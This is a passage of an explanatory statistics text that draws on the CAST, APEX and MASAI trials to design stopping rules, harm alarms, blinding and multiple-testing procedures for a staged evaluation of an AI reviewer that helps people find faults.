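Few patients were taking moricizine and its early results were slightly favourable, so the committee let that part of the trial continue as CAST-II. In the original trial, everyone took an active drug during the initial trying-out period, so nobody could tell whether the drugs caused the deaths in those weeks. At the committee's request, CAST-II randomly assigned patients to moricizine or placebo from the first day.

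By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine had died suddenly in the first two weeks, compared with 3 on placebo. The chance that the main comparison would favour the drug had dropped below 10%, and the committee stopped CAST-II as well. Stage B could miss similar early harm if the team starts the comparison only after every human reviewer has had a practice period with the AI reviewer, because any harm done while people are getting used to the tool would go unmeasured.

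DeMets and Friedman also draw a lesson about surrogates, which are outcomes that researchers measure in place of the one they care about. Extra heartbeats predicted death, but suppressing them did not prevent it. Stages A and B also use a surrogate, which is the share of planted or known faults that the reviewers catch. An AI reviewer could raise that share and still make live work more dangerous, for instance if people stopped looking for the kinds of fault it never flags, so Stage C needs its own count of harmful events.

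### Why harm can need a lower bar

Symmetric boundaries, like CAST's, require equally strong evidence for benefit and for harm. In *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman review nine trials, most of which used symmetric boundaries. In *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) think more trials should use asymmetric boundaries, which require less evidence for harm. Their example is MERIT-HF, a trial of a beta-blocker in heart failure. Doctors had until then avoided these drugs in heart failure because they might be harmful. The trial's committee needed a Z of 3.5 to stop early for benefit, but only about 2.6 in the direction of harm, falling to 2.3 by the end.

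How far to lower the standard of evidence for stopping a trial for harm depends on what people would do without the trial. If a treatment is new, a moderately bad trend is enough to drop it, because patients lose only a treatment they never had. If doctors already use it widely, weak evidence of harm will not change their habits, and a trial that stops on such evidence may leave more people at risk. The committee of PROMISE, a trial of the heart-failure drug milrinone, waited for stronger evidence. Milrinone improved heart function and the ability to exercise, so some patients might have accepted a higher risk of death. The committee stopped the trial only when deaths reached 168 on the drug and 127 on placebo, long after a survival benefit had become unlikely.

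In Stage B, a mirrored boundary would stop the experiment for harm at the first look only if people using the AI reviewer caught at least 16 percentage points fewer faults than people working without it. If the reviewer really lowers the catch rate from 70% to 62%, the mirrored boundary would stop 2% of experiments at the first look, while a boundary at a Z of −2 would stop 39%. If the reviewer makes no difference, using −2 at both interim looks raises the chance of a false alarm from 0.6% to just under 4%. If it brings the hoped-for gain of 8 points, the chance of a false alarm with −2 is below one in 10,000. The −2 boundary therefore has little downside in Stage B, since its false alarms mostly end experiments on methods that do not help much.

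A harm boundary of −2 would have stopped ISIS-1, a trial of the beta-blocker atenolol after a heart attack, before it showed a benefit. Early on, its committee saw excess deaths on the drug at two standard errors but continued the trial. After 16,000 patients, atenolol had reduced mortality by 15%, a modest benefit that early chance variation could easily hide. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in women with heart disease, the relative risk was 1.8 after one year and 0.99 after four. DeMets and colleagues call complete reversals like the one in ISIS-1 uncommon, but say that bad trends often fade as data accumulate.

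### A harm boundary for Stage C

In Stage C, harmful events are too rare for a Z statistic to work well, so the team has to count them. A harmful event is a missed fault that damages a running system. Suppose 1% of live tasks led to one before the AI reviewer was introduced. The team plans 300 live tasks with the reviewer and wants to find out quickly if the rate has tripled. The null hypothesis is that the rate is still at most 1%.

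A simple rule would stop at the seventh event, whenever it occurs. That rule is slow, because seven events will rarely occur in the first 100 tasks even at the tripled rate. The team can add lower bars early on, such as four events within 100 tasks or six within 200. Writing $X_n$ for the number of events in the first $n$ tasks, the chance of a false alarm is

$$P(X_{100}\ge 4) + P(X_{100}\le 3,\ X_{200}\ge 6) + P(X_{100}\le 3,\ X_{200}\le 5,\ X_{300}\ge 7)$$

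At a true rate of 1%, the three terms are 1.8%, 1.0% and 1.9%, which add up to about 4.7%. The team can check the count after every task without raising this total, because the threshold stays the same within each block of 100 tasks and the count never falls.

| Events that trigger the alarm within 100, 200 and 300 tasks | False alarm if the rate is 1% | Alarm by task 300 if the rate is 3% | Alarm by task 100 if the rate is 3% |
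|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7 | 3.3% | 80% | 3% |
| 4, 6, 7 | 4.7% | 81% | 35% |
| 3, 5, 6 | 13.7% | 91% | 58% |

Lowering each threshold by one event, from 4, 6 and 7 to 3, 5 and 6, nearly triples the false alarms but cuts the chance of missing a tripled rate from 19% to 9%. For Stage C, the lower thresholds look better, provided that the alarm only pauses live use until somebody has examined the events. A one-in-seven chance of an unnecessary pause is tolerable for a new method that people can do without for a week. If the alarm ended the project permanently, the higher thresholds would be fairer. Neither set of thresholds is sensitive to small changes. Even with the lower ones, a doubling of the rate to 2% triggers the alarm only 62% of the time.

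Harm may also take time to appear. If the team follows each task for 30 days and counts only tasks with complete follow-up, the alarm comes late. If the team counts every task in full as soon as the task begins, recent tasks look safer than they are. Martens, Lian and Logan (2025), in *TITE-Safety*, count each event when it happens and each unfinished case as the fraction of its follow-up completed. Sixty finished tasks and 80 that are halfway through, all without harm, would count as 100. In simulated drug trials, their method reduced the expected number of harmful events by 20% or more compared with waiting for complete follow-up, while keeping false alarms close to the intended rate.

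The rule depends on a 1% figure from older work. If the live tasks are harder, the alarm may go off even though the AI reviewer is not the cause. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends comparing the arms when an event could also happen without the treatment, so the team could assign a random share of live tasks to people working without the AI reviewer. Some events need no comparison because the cause is clear from a single case. If the AI reviewer labels a dangerous change as safe and a person relies on that label, the team should pause at once.

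### Who may see the interim results

A data monitoring committee advises the sponsor, which makes the decision but almost always accepts the advice, according to the SISCER slides. The FDA recommends a written charter, ideally in place before the first participant enrols, that sets out the committee's meetings, the data it will see and the recommendations it can make. US rules require such a committee only for certain emergency trials without informed consent. The FDA's 2024 guidance is still a draft, according to *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, a page by Advarra, which sells trial services.

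The table applies the FDA's division of roles to Stage B.

| Role in a drug trial | Role in Stage B | Access to results |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring committee | Outside advisers | Full results by arm |
| Independent statisticians | An analyst with no other role in the project | Full results by arm |
| Sponsor and steering committee | Managers and the project team | Totals for both arms together |
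| Experts who judge outcomes | Graders of missed faults | Single cases, without the arm |
| Investigators and participants | Human reviewers | Their own assignments only |

The FDA regards results labelled A and B as unblinded, so it would not have let the CAST sponsor see the tables for Drug X and Drug Y. Coded labels also work badly with asymmetric boundaries, because a committee that does not know which arm received the treatment cannot tell whether to apply the boundary for benefit or the less strict one for harm. In both its own guidance and its text of ICH E20, the FDA expects the committee to have unblinded data.

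ICH E20 warns that an adaptation can reveal the interim result. This also applies to Stage B, even though its sample size is fixed. If the experiment continues after the second look, anyone who knows the boundary of 2.511 can work out that the observed gain was below 7.6 points, less than the 8 points the team hoped for. An enthusiastic team might then start coaching the human reviewers.

For designs that change the sample size, ICH suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each is compatible with a wide range of results. It also suggests putting the details of the rule in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter. The Stage B team could do the same with its boundaries, but it would have to deposit a dated copy with someone outside the company so that others could later check that the boundaries were fixed in advance.

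### Independence in an AI laboratory

An AI laboratory may build the AI reviewer, assign the tasks, pay the graders and profit from a good result. The FDA advises against committee members who have ongoing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, beyond their fee, and against people known to hold strong views on the treatment. In AI, this would exclude many of the people who best understand the systems. The FDA acknowledges that defining independence too narrowly excludes knowledgeable researchers, and suggests letting insiders contribute in limited roles. A laboratory could choose an outside chair and an outside statistician, neither of whom owns its shares, and let its engineers explain the system in sessions that don't include results by arm.

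Blinding is harder in an AI experiment than in a hospital trial, because results often go straight into logs and dashboards that the whole team can open. The laboratory would have to store the arm labels separately from the grades and record who opens both, as ICH recommends for any access by a sponsor. The restriction should also cover AI agents that can read the project's files, since they may help write the analysis or summarise the data for the team.

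Blinding helps the laboratory too. If a better model comes out halfway through Stage B, a team that has not seen the interim results can change its plan without anyone suspecting it of trying to rescue a failing experiment. The FDA cites this freedom to respond to outside news as one reason for using independent committees.

The main practical objection to monitoring committees is that they are slow. They typically meet once or twice a year, according to SISCER, and an AI experiment may be over in a week. Even in CAST, where people were dying, about eleven weeks passed between the coordinating centre's warning and the decision to stop. The FDA concedes that a committee may be impractical and of little value when a trial enrols quickly and follow-up is short.

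For short trials that still need oversight, it suggests planned pauses, such as before each increase in dose, or an independent monitor who can act quickly. Both fit the example experiment. The committee could meet at the gates between stages, where the team has to stop anyway. During Stage C, the outside statistician could update the count daily, much as CAST's coordinating centre did monthly, and would have authority to pause live use when the count reaches 3, 5 or 6. The committee would then need to meet only after an alarm, within a day or two. This arrangement adds little delay while things go well. At a true rate of 1%, about six in seven runs of Stage C would finish without a pause.

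## The APEX trial of betrixaban: testing in a fixed order

A stopping boundary controls false positives when a team tests one claim several times. Most teams want to make several claims from one experiment, and each extra claim adds another chance of a false positive. A team can limit this risk by testing the claims in an order chosen beforehand and stopping at the first failure. In APEX, a trial of the blood thinner betrixaban, this rule left a fairly strong overall result formally unproven.

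People in hospital with heart failure, pneumonia or a stroke often lie still for days, and blood clots can form in their leg veins and travel to the lungs, which can be fatal. Doctors usually inject a blood thinner for one to two weeks, but the risk lasts longer. Three earlier trials of longer treatment with other drugs had failed to show that the benefit outweighed the extra bleeding. In APEX, Portola Pharmaceuticals compared 35 to 42 days of betrixaban capsules with the usual 6 to 14 days of enoxaparin injections. Between 2012 and 2015, its investigators randomly assigned 7,513 patients. They counted how many had a clot in the leg veins or lungs, or died from a clot. Most of the clots caused no symptoms and appeared only on the ultrasound scan that each patient was due to have at the end of treatment.

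In 2014, with the trial under way, Portola changed its plan so that it would test three nested groups of patients in order, from the narrowest to the widest. It did so because one of the earlier trials had suggested that longer treatment would help most in patients who were 75 or older or had a high level of D-dimer, a protein fragment that forms when clots break down. The narrowest group made up 62% of the patients and the next 91%, according to TCTMD's *Novel Oral Anticoagulant for VTE Prevention Misses Primary Endpoint in APEX*.

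| Group, in order of testing | Events on betrixaban | Events on enoxaparin | Relative risk (95% interval) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High D-dimer | 6.9% | 8.5% | 0.81 (0.65 to 1.00) | 0.054 |
| High D-dimer, or aged 75 or over | 5.6% | 7.1% | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.98) | 0.03 |
| All patients | 5.3% | 7.0% | 0.76 (0.63 to 0.92) | 0.006 |

A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Each group's result had to reach p < 0.05 before the next group's result could count as confirmatory. The first group's result did not reach that threshold, so the other two results became exploratory, meaning that they could suggest a benefit but not establish one.

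The first group's result missed significance partly because the group was smaller, with 298 events compared with 388 in the whole trial. If the relative risk among all patients had also been 0.81, the whole trial would have had a p-value of about 0.03. Selecting patients by D-dimer also failed to identify a group that benefited more. Among the patients outside the first group, 2.8% had an event on betrixaban and 4.7% on enoxaparin, a relative risk of about 0.59. Those patients seem to have benefited at least as much as the ones Portola put first, although the difference could easily be chance.

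### One disputed patient

Portola later argued that the first group had in fact passed. Its argument concerned one patient on enoxaparin, called "patient X" in the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2018). This patient had no symptoms at the scheduled visit on day 35. On day 38 a scan showed a clot, and the patient reported symptoms later that day.

Under the analysis plan, a clot with symptoms counted only if it occurred by the scheduled visit, and patient X's came three days too late. A clot found on a scan did not count separately if symptoms began the same day. The contract research firm that analysed the trial applied both rules and left patient X out. Including patient X lowers the first p-value from 0.054 to 0.048, and the other two groups then pass as well.

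According to Portola, academic groups working on the trial had counted the patient before anyone saw the results by treatment. If so, nobody invented that reading to rescue the trial. But Portola had chosen the firm's reading at the time and argued for the other only after the first test had missed significance. A team can find such gaps before an experiment starts by running its analysis code on made-up data that includes awkward cases. In Stage B, one such case would be a person who reports the right fault after the task deadline.

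### The FDA's approval and the European refusal

The FDA approved betrixaban on 23 June 2017 for adults hospitalized with an acute illness who were at risk of clots because of restricted mobility and other factors. Pharmaceutical Business Review reported that the agency had not planned to consult an advisory committee.

In its approval notice, the FDA (2017) relied on the result for the whole trial. It reported events in 4.4% of patients on betrixaban and 6% on enoxaparin, a relative risk of 0.75. These rates are lower than those in the table because the FDA included all 7,441 patients who took a study drug, even those without a usable scan. Major bleeding was about equally common, at 0.67% on betrixaban and 0.57% on enoxaparin. The FDA's *Drug Trial Snapshots* page for the public also gives a relative risk of 0.75 for patients aged 75 or over. The FDA did not explain in its notice how it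 had weighed the missed first test, which BioCentury's *FDA approves Portola's Bevyxxa betrixaban to prevent VTE* reported at the time.

The European Medicines Agency's medicines committee recommended refusal in March 2018. Portola asked for a re-examination, and the committee confirmed its opinion in July. The refusal became final on 20 September 2018, according to the agency's *Dexxience* page, which uses the drug's European brand name.

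The first of the committee's two main grounds was that APEX had not shown convincingly that the drug worked. The committee accepted that the trial would formally succeed with patient X included, but according to the European Medicines Agency report, the results "can by no means be considered compelling". The committee argued that significance in a trial of thousands should not depend on one patient. It wanted stronger evidence than usual because APEX was the only large trial of the drug for this use and the three earlier trials of longer treatment had failed. It asked for a second trial.

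Missing scans added to the doubt. The trial had no usable scan for 609 patients on betrixaban and 546 on enoxaparin who also had no clot with symptoms. When Portola estimated the missing results, the p-value for the first group rose to 0.11, or to 0.22 under a more cautious assumption. For all patients, it rose only to 0.008 and 0.027. Because the overall p-value stayed below 0.05 under both assumptions, the trial is good evidence that betrixaban prevented some clots.

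The committee's other ground was bleeding, which was major or otherwise clinically relevant in 3.1% of patients on betrixaban and 1.6% on enoxaparin. In the first week, when both groups were taking an active drug, patients on betrixaban bled more and had no fewer clots. The committee was also unsure how much the symptomless clots mattered, and most of the benefit was a reduction in these clots.

Three statisticians wrote in support of Portola that the emphasis on the first group had been "misguided" and that they would have tested all patients first. They had a good case, since the trial gave no sign that the drug's relative effect depended on D-dimer. But they wrote after the results had shown which order would have succeeded. The European agency had also advised Portola in March 2014 that the order could be acceptable if the company could show that it had not used unblinded results to choose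 it. Testing all patients first would have answered much of the committee's objection about efficacy, but not its concern about bleeding.

### Why a fixed order does not split alpha

Testing several outcomes raises the type I error rate, as repeated looks at the data do. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) puts the chance of at least one false positive at about 7% for three independent outcomes and 22% for ten, when each is tested at a one-sided alpha of 2.5%. Bonferroni's method, the simplest correction, divides alpha equally among the tests, so each of three tests gets 0.83%. If the tests follow a fixed order, each can use the full 2.5%.

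To see why, list the null hypotheses in order and suppose that number $k$ is the first true one. The team can reject any later one only after rejecting number $k$, so it cannot make a single type I error without making one there:

$$P(\text{any type I error}) \le P(p_k \le \alpha) \le \alpha$$

The argument holds however the results are correlated, so it works for nested groups like those in APEX. It also holds when effects earlier in the list are real, because rejecting a false null hypothesis is not an error. But it depends on the team fixing the order in advance and stopping at the first failure. A team that chooses the order after seeing the p-values can put the small ones first and claim every result below 0.025, which is the same as making no correction.

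The drawback is that after one failure, no later result can count as statistically significant. The FDA gives an example with p-values of 0.59 and 0.001, in that order. The second result is not significant, although it would have been under Bonferroni's method. By the same rule, the p-value of 0.006 for all patients in APEX is not significant either. The FDA approved the drug five years before it issued this guidance, but the approval and the guidance don't necessarily conflict. The FDA also says in the guidance that it considers more than the hypothesis tests in a single trial when it judges whether a drug works.

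The FDA says that teams often order their tests by clinical relevance or likelihood of success, but that they often cannot know the best order beforehand. Portola first tested the group it expected to benefit most, which turned out to be the wrong order.

### Three claims in Stage B

So far, Stage B has tested only whether people catch more faults with the AI reviewer's help. The team also wants to show that reviews take less time and that false alarms, in which a person reports a fault that is not there, do not become much more frequent. The team has to define "much more frequent" with a number called the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest increase over current practice that it would still accept. The null hypothesis for false alarms is that the increase is at least as large as the margin.

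Suppose for now that the team analyses the data only once, at the end. People caught 468 of 630 faults with help and 438 without, a gain of 4.8 percentage points with a Z of 1.88. Alpha is 0.025, and the one-sided p-values are 0.030 for more faults caught, 0.001 for false alarms and 0.020 for shorter reviews.

If the team tests the claims in that order, the first one fails and the team can't confirm any of them. If it had tested the claim about false alarms first and the one about review time second, it could have confirmed both. But that order would be hard to defend, because the AI reviewer is meant to help people find faults.

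Holm's procedure lets the data set the order. The team sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first failure. In Stage B:

- The smallest p-value is 0.001, for false alarms. It is below 0.025/3, or 0.0083, so the team confirms the claim.
- The next is 0.020, for review time. It is above 0.025/2, or 0.0125, so the team stops.
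- The team does not test the claim about faults, and it would have failed anyway, because 0.030 is above the whole alpha.

Holm's procedure controls the type I error even though the thresholds rise. Suppose two of the three null hypotheses are true. When the team first rejects a true one, it can have already rejected at most the one false hypothesis, so the threshold is at most $\alpha/2$. The chance that either true hypothesis has a p-value below $\alpha/2$ is at most $\alpha$. The same reasoning works for any number of hypotheses, however their p-values are correlated.

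This flexibility reduces power. If the reviewer really raises the catch rate by 8 points, a test at 0.025 detects the gain 90% of the time, but a test at 0.0083 detects it only about 80% of the time. Bonferroni's method would need about 810 tasks per arm instead of 630 to restore 90% power. Holm's procedure loses less power, because a claim that passes early raises the threshold for the others.

### Gatekeeping between families of claims

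Gatekeeping applies a fixed order to groups of claims, called families. The first family usually contains the claims that justify the experiment, and the next contains other useful claims. In Stage B, the first family could cover faults and false alarms, and the second could cover review time.

In serial gatekeeping, the team tests the second family only if every claim in the first passes. Because all of them must pass, each is tested at the full 0.025 level. With the Stage B data, the claim about faults fails, so the team confirms nothing.

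Parallel gatekeeping requires only one success in the first family, so the team has two chances and must split its alpha, testing faults and false alarms at 0.0125 each. The test for faults fails, but the test for false alarms succeeds and releases its 0.0125 for review time. The p-value for review time is 0.020, which is too high, so the team confirms only the claim about false alarms.

### Passing alpha along a graph

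Bretz and colleagues introduced a graphical method in 2009 that covers all these procedures. The team draws a point for each claim and gives each point a starting alpha, so that the alphas add up to 0.025. Weighted arrows between the points set how much of a confirmed claim's alpha goes to each of the others. The weights on the arrows leaving a point add up to 1. A fixed order is a chain in which the first claim starts with all the alpha and passes all of it to the next. In Holm's procedure, every claim starts with an equal share and, once confirmed, splits it equally among the others.

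When the team confirms claim $i$, it removes that point and updates the alphas and weights of the remaining ones:

$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j + \alpha_i\, g_{ij}, \qquad g_{jk} \leftarrow \frac{g_{jk} + g_{ji}\, g_{ik}}{1 - g_{ji}\, g_{ij}}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the weight on the arrow from $i$ to $j$. The first formula reallocates the alpha, and the second redirects arrows that passed through the removed point.

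Suppose the Stage B team starts with an alpha of 0.020 for the claim about faults, 0.005 for the claim about false alarms and zero for the claim about review time. If the faults claim passes, the team splits its alpha equally between the other two. If the false-alarm claim passes, all of its alpha goes to the faults claim, and if the review-time claim passes, all of its alpha goes to the false-alarm claim. With the p-values above, the faults claim fails at 0.020, but the false-alarm claim passes at 0.005. The team then adds that 0.005 to the faults claim and tests it again at 0.025, where it still fails because its p-value is 0.030.

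If 470 faults had been caught with help instead of 468, that p-value would have fallen to 0.022. On the graph, the test on faults would then fail at 0.020 but pass at 0.025, after receiving the alpha from false alarms. All 0.025 would then move to review time, which would also pass. The table compares the procedures, assuming the other two p-values stay the same.

| Procedure | Claims confirmed with 468 faults | Claims confirmed with 470 faults |
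|---|---|---|
| Fixed order: faults, false alarms, time | None | All three |
| Fixed order: false alarms, time, faults | False alarms, time | All three |
| Holm | False alarms | False alarms |
| Serial gatekeeping | None | All three |
| Parallel gatekeeping | False alarms | False alarms |
| Graph | False alarms | All three |

No procedure in the table can confirm the claim about faults at a p-value of 0.030, because each tests it at a level of at most 0.025. The choice of procedure affects what else the team may claim. If the team tests faults first, every claim depends on that test, and two faults out of 630 determine whether the team can make three claims or none. Those two faults barely affect the result under Holm's procedure, but the team loses claims that it could have made with a well-chosen order.

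The graph looks like a good compromise, but a team can keep adjusting its weights endlessly, so the team should set them before the first task and keep the number of claims small. The FDA recommends limiting secondary outcomes because having many of them lowers the chance of confirming any one, or means the last in the testing order may never be tested.

### Claiming a result and exposing people

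In gatekeeping, a "gate" is a condition for claiming a result, but between Stages B and C it is a condition for exposing people to the next stage. The team has to write a separate rule for each, since a claim may be true without being a reason to start Stage C.

Under Holm's procedure, the Stage B data confirm that false alarms do not become much more frequent. An AI reviewer that never flagged anything would probably pass that test too. If any one confirmed claim were enough to open the gate to Stage C, the team could start live use of a tool that had not been shown to help anyone find a fault.

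Both agencies also treated whether Portola could claim that betrixaban was better than enoxaparin as a separate decision from whether patients could receive it. Portola's plan ruled out the claim, but the FDA still let doctors prescribe the drug. The European committee refused approval even after considering the case in which including patient X made the first test pass.

The gate from Stage B to Stage C should require both more faults caught and an acceptable rate of false alarms, each tested at the 0.025 level. The team can still make a claim about review time if testing gets that far, but the gate shouldn't depend on it. This is serial gatekeeping, so the same tests can decide whether the gate opens and support the team's claims. The gate opens wrongly at most 2.5% of the time, because opening it when either null hypothesis is true means rejecting that true hypothesis.

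The drawback is that good reviewers fail more often. In the FDA's example, two independent outcomes have 80% power each, so the chance of success on both is only 64%. If both Stage B tests have 90% power and are independent, the gate opens for a good reviewer 81% of the time. Raising this to 90% would take about 775 tasks per arm, assuming that the power of the two tests grows at the same rate. The FDA does not accept loosening alpha for each outcome to recover the lost power, because the drug has to work on both.

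A team could choose a more lenient gate for exposure. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in faults caught runs from −0.2 to 9.7 points, which practically rules out the possibility that the AI reviewer made people worse at finding faults. If reviews also became much faster, a gate that required only "no worse" might be reasonable for a small, closely watched Stage C. But the Stage B team decided before the experiment that only a gain would open its gate. If it switched to the lenient rule after seeing the p-value of 0.030, it would be arguing for a different plan from the one it had followed, as Portola's statisticians did, though with a better argument. The gate stays shut, whatever the team concludes about the AI reviewer from such a narrow miss.

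### Ordered tests with interim looks

Because Stage B has three looks, it has both problems, with several claims each tested several times. Suppose the team uses the stopping boundaries of 3.710, 2.511 and 1.993 only for faults, stops the experiment once the result for faults crosses its boundary, and then tests a later claim, such as shorter reviews, at the ordinary threshold of 1.96. That threshold can be too lenient even though the team tests the later claim only once, because the results for faults determine when it does so. If an unusually easy batch of tasks makes people in the aided arm both faster and better at finding faults, the experiment is more likely to stop just when review time also looks good by chance.

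Suppose the AI reviewer raises the catch rate by the expected 8 points but has no effect on review time. The probability of a false claim about time is at most 2.5% if chance variation in the two measures is unrelated, and about 4.0% if it is perfectly positively correlated. Real data would probably fall in between.

The solution is to give every claim its own boundaries for all three looks, each set calculated with the full alpha of 2.5%. The proof for a fixed order then works as before. The first true null hypothesis in the list has at most a 2.5% chance of being rejected across the three looks, and the team cannot wrongly reject a later one without wrongly rejecting that one first.

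The claims need not share the same type of boundary. Suppose the experiment stops at the second look because the result for faults has crossed its boundary. The result for review time would need a Z of 2.511 with the O'Brien-Fleming type of spending function, or 2.289 with Pocock's boundary. The observed p-value of 0.020 corresponds to a Z of 2.05, which is too low for either. At the last look, the same Z would pass the O'Brien-Fleming type, which requires 1.993, but still fail Pocock's. Pocock's boundary is therefore better for a claim later in the order if the team expects to stop early, and the O'Brien-Fleming type is better if the experiment will probably run to the end.

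Stopping at the second look may also leave too few tasks to show that false alarms are acceptable. Since both claims must be confirmed to pass the gate to Stage C, the experiment should continue until both have crossed their boundaries or it reaches 630 tasks. A claim that has crossed its boundary stays confirmed while the experiment continues.

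## The MASAI breast-screening trial: an AI system tested in stages

Before the gate to Stage C can open, the Stage B team has to show that false alarms have not become much more frequent, and it still has to decide how large an increase to allow. Swedish radiologists faced a similar decision in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). They wanted AI to do some of the mammogram reading and had to decide how many additional missed cancers they would accept.

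In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI's investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the roughly 7% of mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read nearly all the others. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious spots. Radiologists were to switch on these marks only after reading the image without them. A radiologist always decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

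The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after radiologists have found nothing suspicious at a screening, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Counting them takes at least two years, so the investigators also planned an earlier safety analysis based on how many cancers the radiologists detected at screening.

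### The safety analysis after 80,000 women

Radiologists might miss more cancers if most mammograms had only one reader. The existing programme detected about 5 cancers per 1,000 women. According to Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the investigators could halt the trial if detection in the AI group fell to a preset floor of 3 per 1,000. They calculated that 80,000 women would give more than 80% power to distinguish a rate of 3 from a rate of 5. The trial reached that number in July 2022, and the investigators had a preliminary count on 20 September.

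| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers detected | 244 | 203 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 6.1 (5.4 to 6.9) | 5.1 (4.4 to 5.8) |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The detection rate in the AI group was twice the floor, with 44.3% less reading, so the trial continued.

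Lång and colleagues called the two detection rates "similar". The ratio between them was 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.5 and a p-value of 0.052. The data were also compatible with a 50% increase, so they are poor evidence of similarity, though they are good evidence that detection had not fallen much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, more carefully treats the analysis as evidence that detection had not declined.

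The full data soon showed a higher detection rate in the AI group. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000. The ratio of the two rates was 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51; p = 0.002).

Among the women who enrolled last, subtracting the earlier counts gives about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.6 in the control group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the system and come to trust it more. Chance could also explain a change of this size. Knowledge of the interim results is a less likely explanation because only the principal investigator had them before enrolment ended. However, she was also one of the 16 radiologists reading mammograms.

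### Reading a confidence interval against a margin

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

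The investigators had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%. The null hypothesis was therefore that the AI group had at least 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.2 or higher. To reject it, the whole confidence interval must lie below 1.2:

$$\ln \hat R + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{x_A}+\frac{1}{x_C}} < \ln 1.2$$

Here $\hat R$ is the observed ratio, and $x_A$ and $x_C$ are the numbers of interval cancers in the AI and control groups, calculated from the published rates as 82 and 93. The left side is 0.168, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.18, and the right side is 0.182, so the AI group passes, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. Gommers and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.41 for a test of whether the two rates differ at all. A trial a tenth of the size, with 8 and 9 interval cancers, would also have found no significant difference, but its confidence interval for the ratio would have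 run from 0.34 to 2.3.

Equivalence testing adds a margin on the other side, and the whole confidence interval must lie between the two margins, such as 0.83 and 1.20. It suits cases where a difference in either direction would be a problem. For example, if the Stage B team wanted to replace its panel of graders halfway through, it would need to show that the new panel was neither stricter nor more lenient than the old one.

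| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | Conclusion with a margin of 1.20 |
|---|---|
| 0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI) | Non-inferior, but neither equivalent nor better |
| 0.65 to 0.95 | Non-inferior and better |
| 0.90 to 1.12 | Non-inferior and equivalent |
| 1.04 to 1.17 | Worse, but still non-inferior |
| 0.60 to 1.40 | Inconclusive |

The 12% reduction in interval cancers in the MASAI trial was not statistically significant, as an expert panel noted in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The AI group had 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Many readers took the result to be stronger than it was. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre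 Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) treated the reduction as established.

The trial also passed narrowly. Two more interval cancers in the AI group, 84 instead of 82, would have raised the upper limit to 1.21. Lång and colleagues had expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power. But with 93 interval cancers in the control group, the trial had only about a one in four chance of passing if AI made no difference, and an 80% chance only if AI prevented about 23% of interval cancers. So the trial needed a fairly favourable result just to show that AI was not much worse. England launched a trial of AI-aided screening in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If its investigators count interval cancers, they could estimate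 the effect far more precisely.

### How to choose a margin

Lång and colleagues briefly explain the 20% margin as a balance between reading workload and interval cancers. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would be 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, while AI saved about 920 readings per 1,000 women in the trial. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, so the margin allowed up to one more interval cancer for about every 52 hours of radiologists' time saved. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the radiologists would do with those hours, and no statistical test can settle it.

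A margin should also be smaller than the benefit of the practice that the new method replaces, or a method could pass after losing the whole benefit. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader added 0.44 detected cancers per 1,000 women. If all of these would have become interval cancers without a second reader, dropping that reader would raise the interval cancer rate by 25%, just outside the margin. If only half would have, the increase would be about 13%, and a large enough trial could find that a single reader without AI was non-inferior. Non-inferiority alone therefore cannot show that the AI system contributed anything, and the evidence for that in MASAI is the rise in detection.

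### A margin for false alarms in Stage B

Suppose people working without the AI reviewer raise false alarms in 8% of tasks, and the team accepts an increase of up to 5 percentage points. If checking a false alarm takes two hours, 5 more false alarms per 100 tasks would add 10 hours to the 200 hours that the reviews take. In return, the team hopes that people will catch 8 more faults per 100 tasks. With 630 tasks per arm, the test has about 90% power to rule out an increase above the 5-point limit if the AI reviewer does not change the false-alarm rate.

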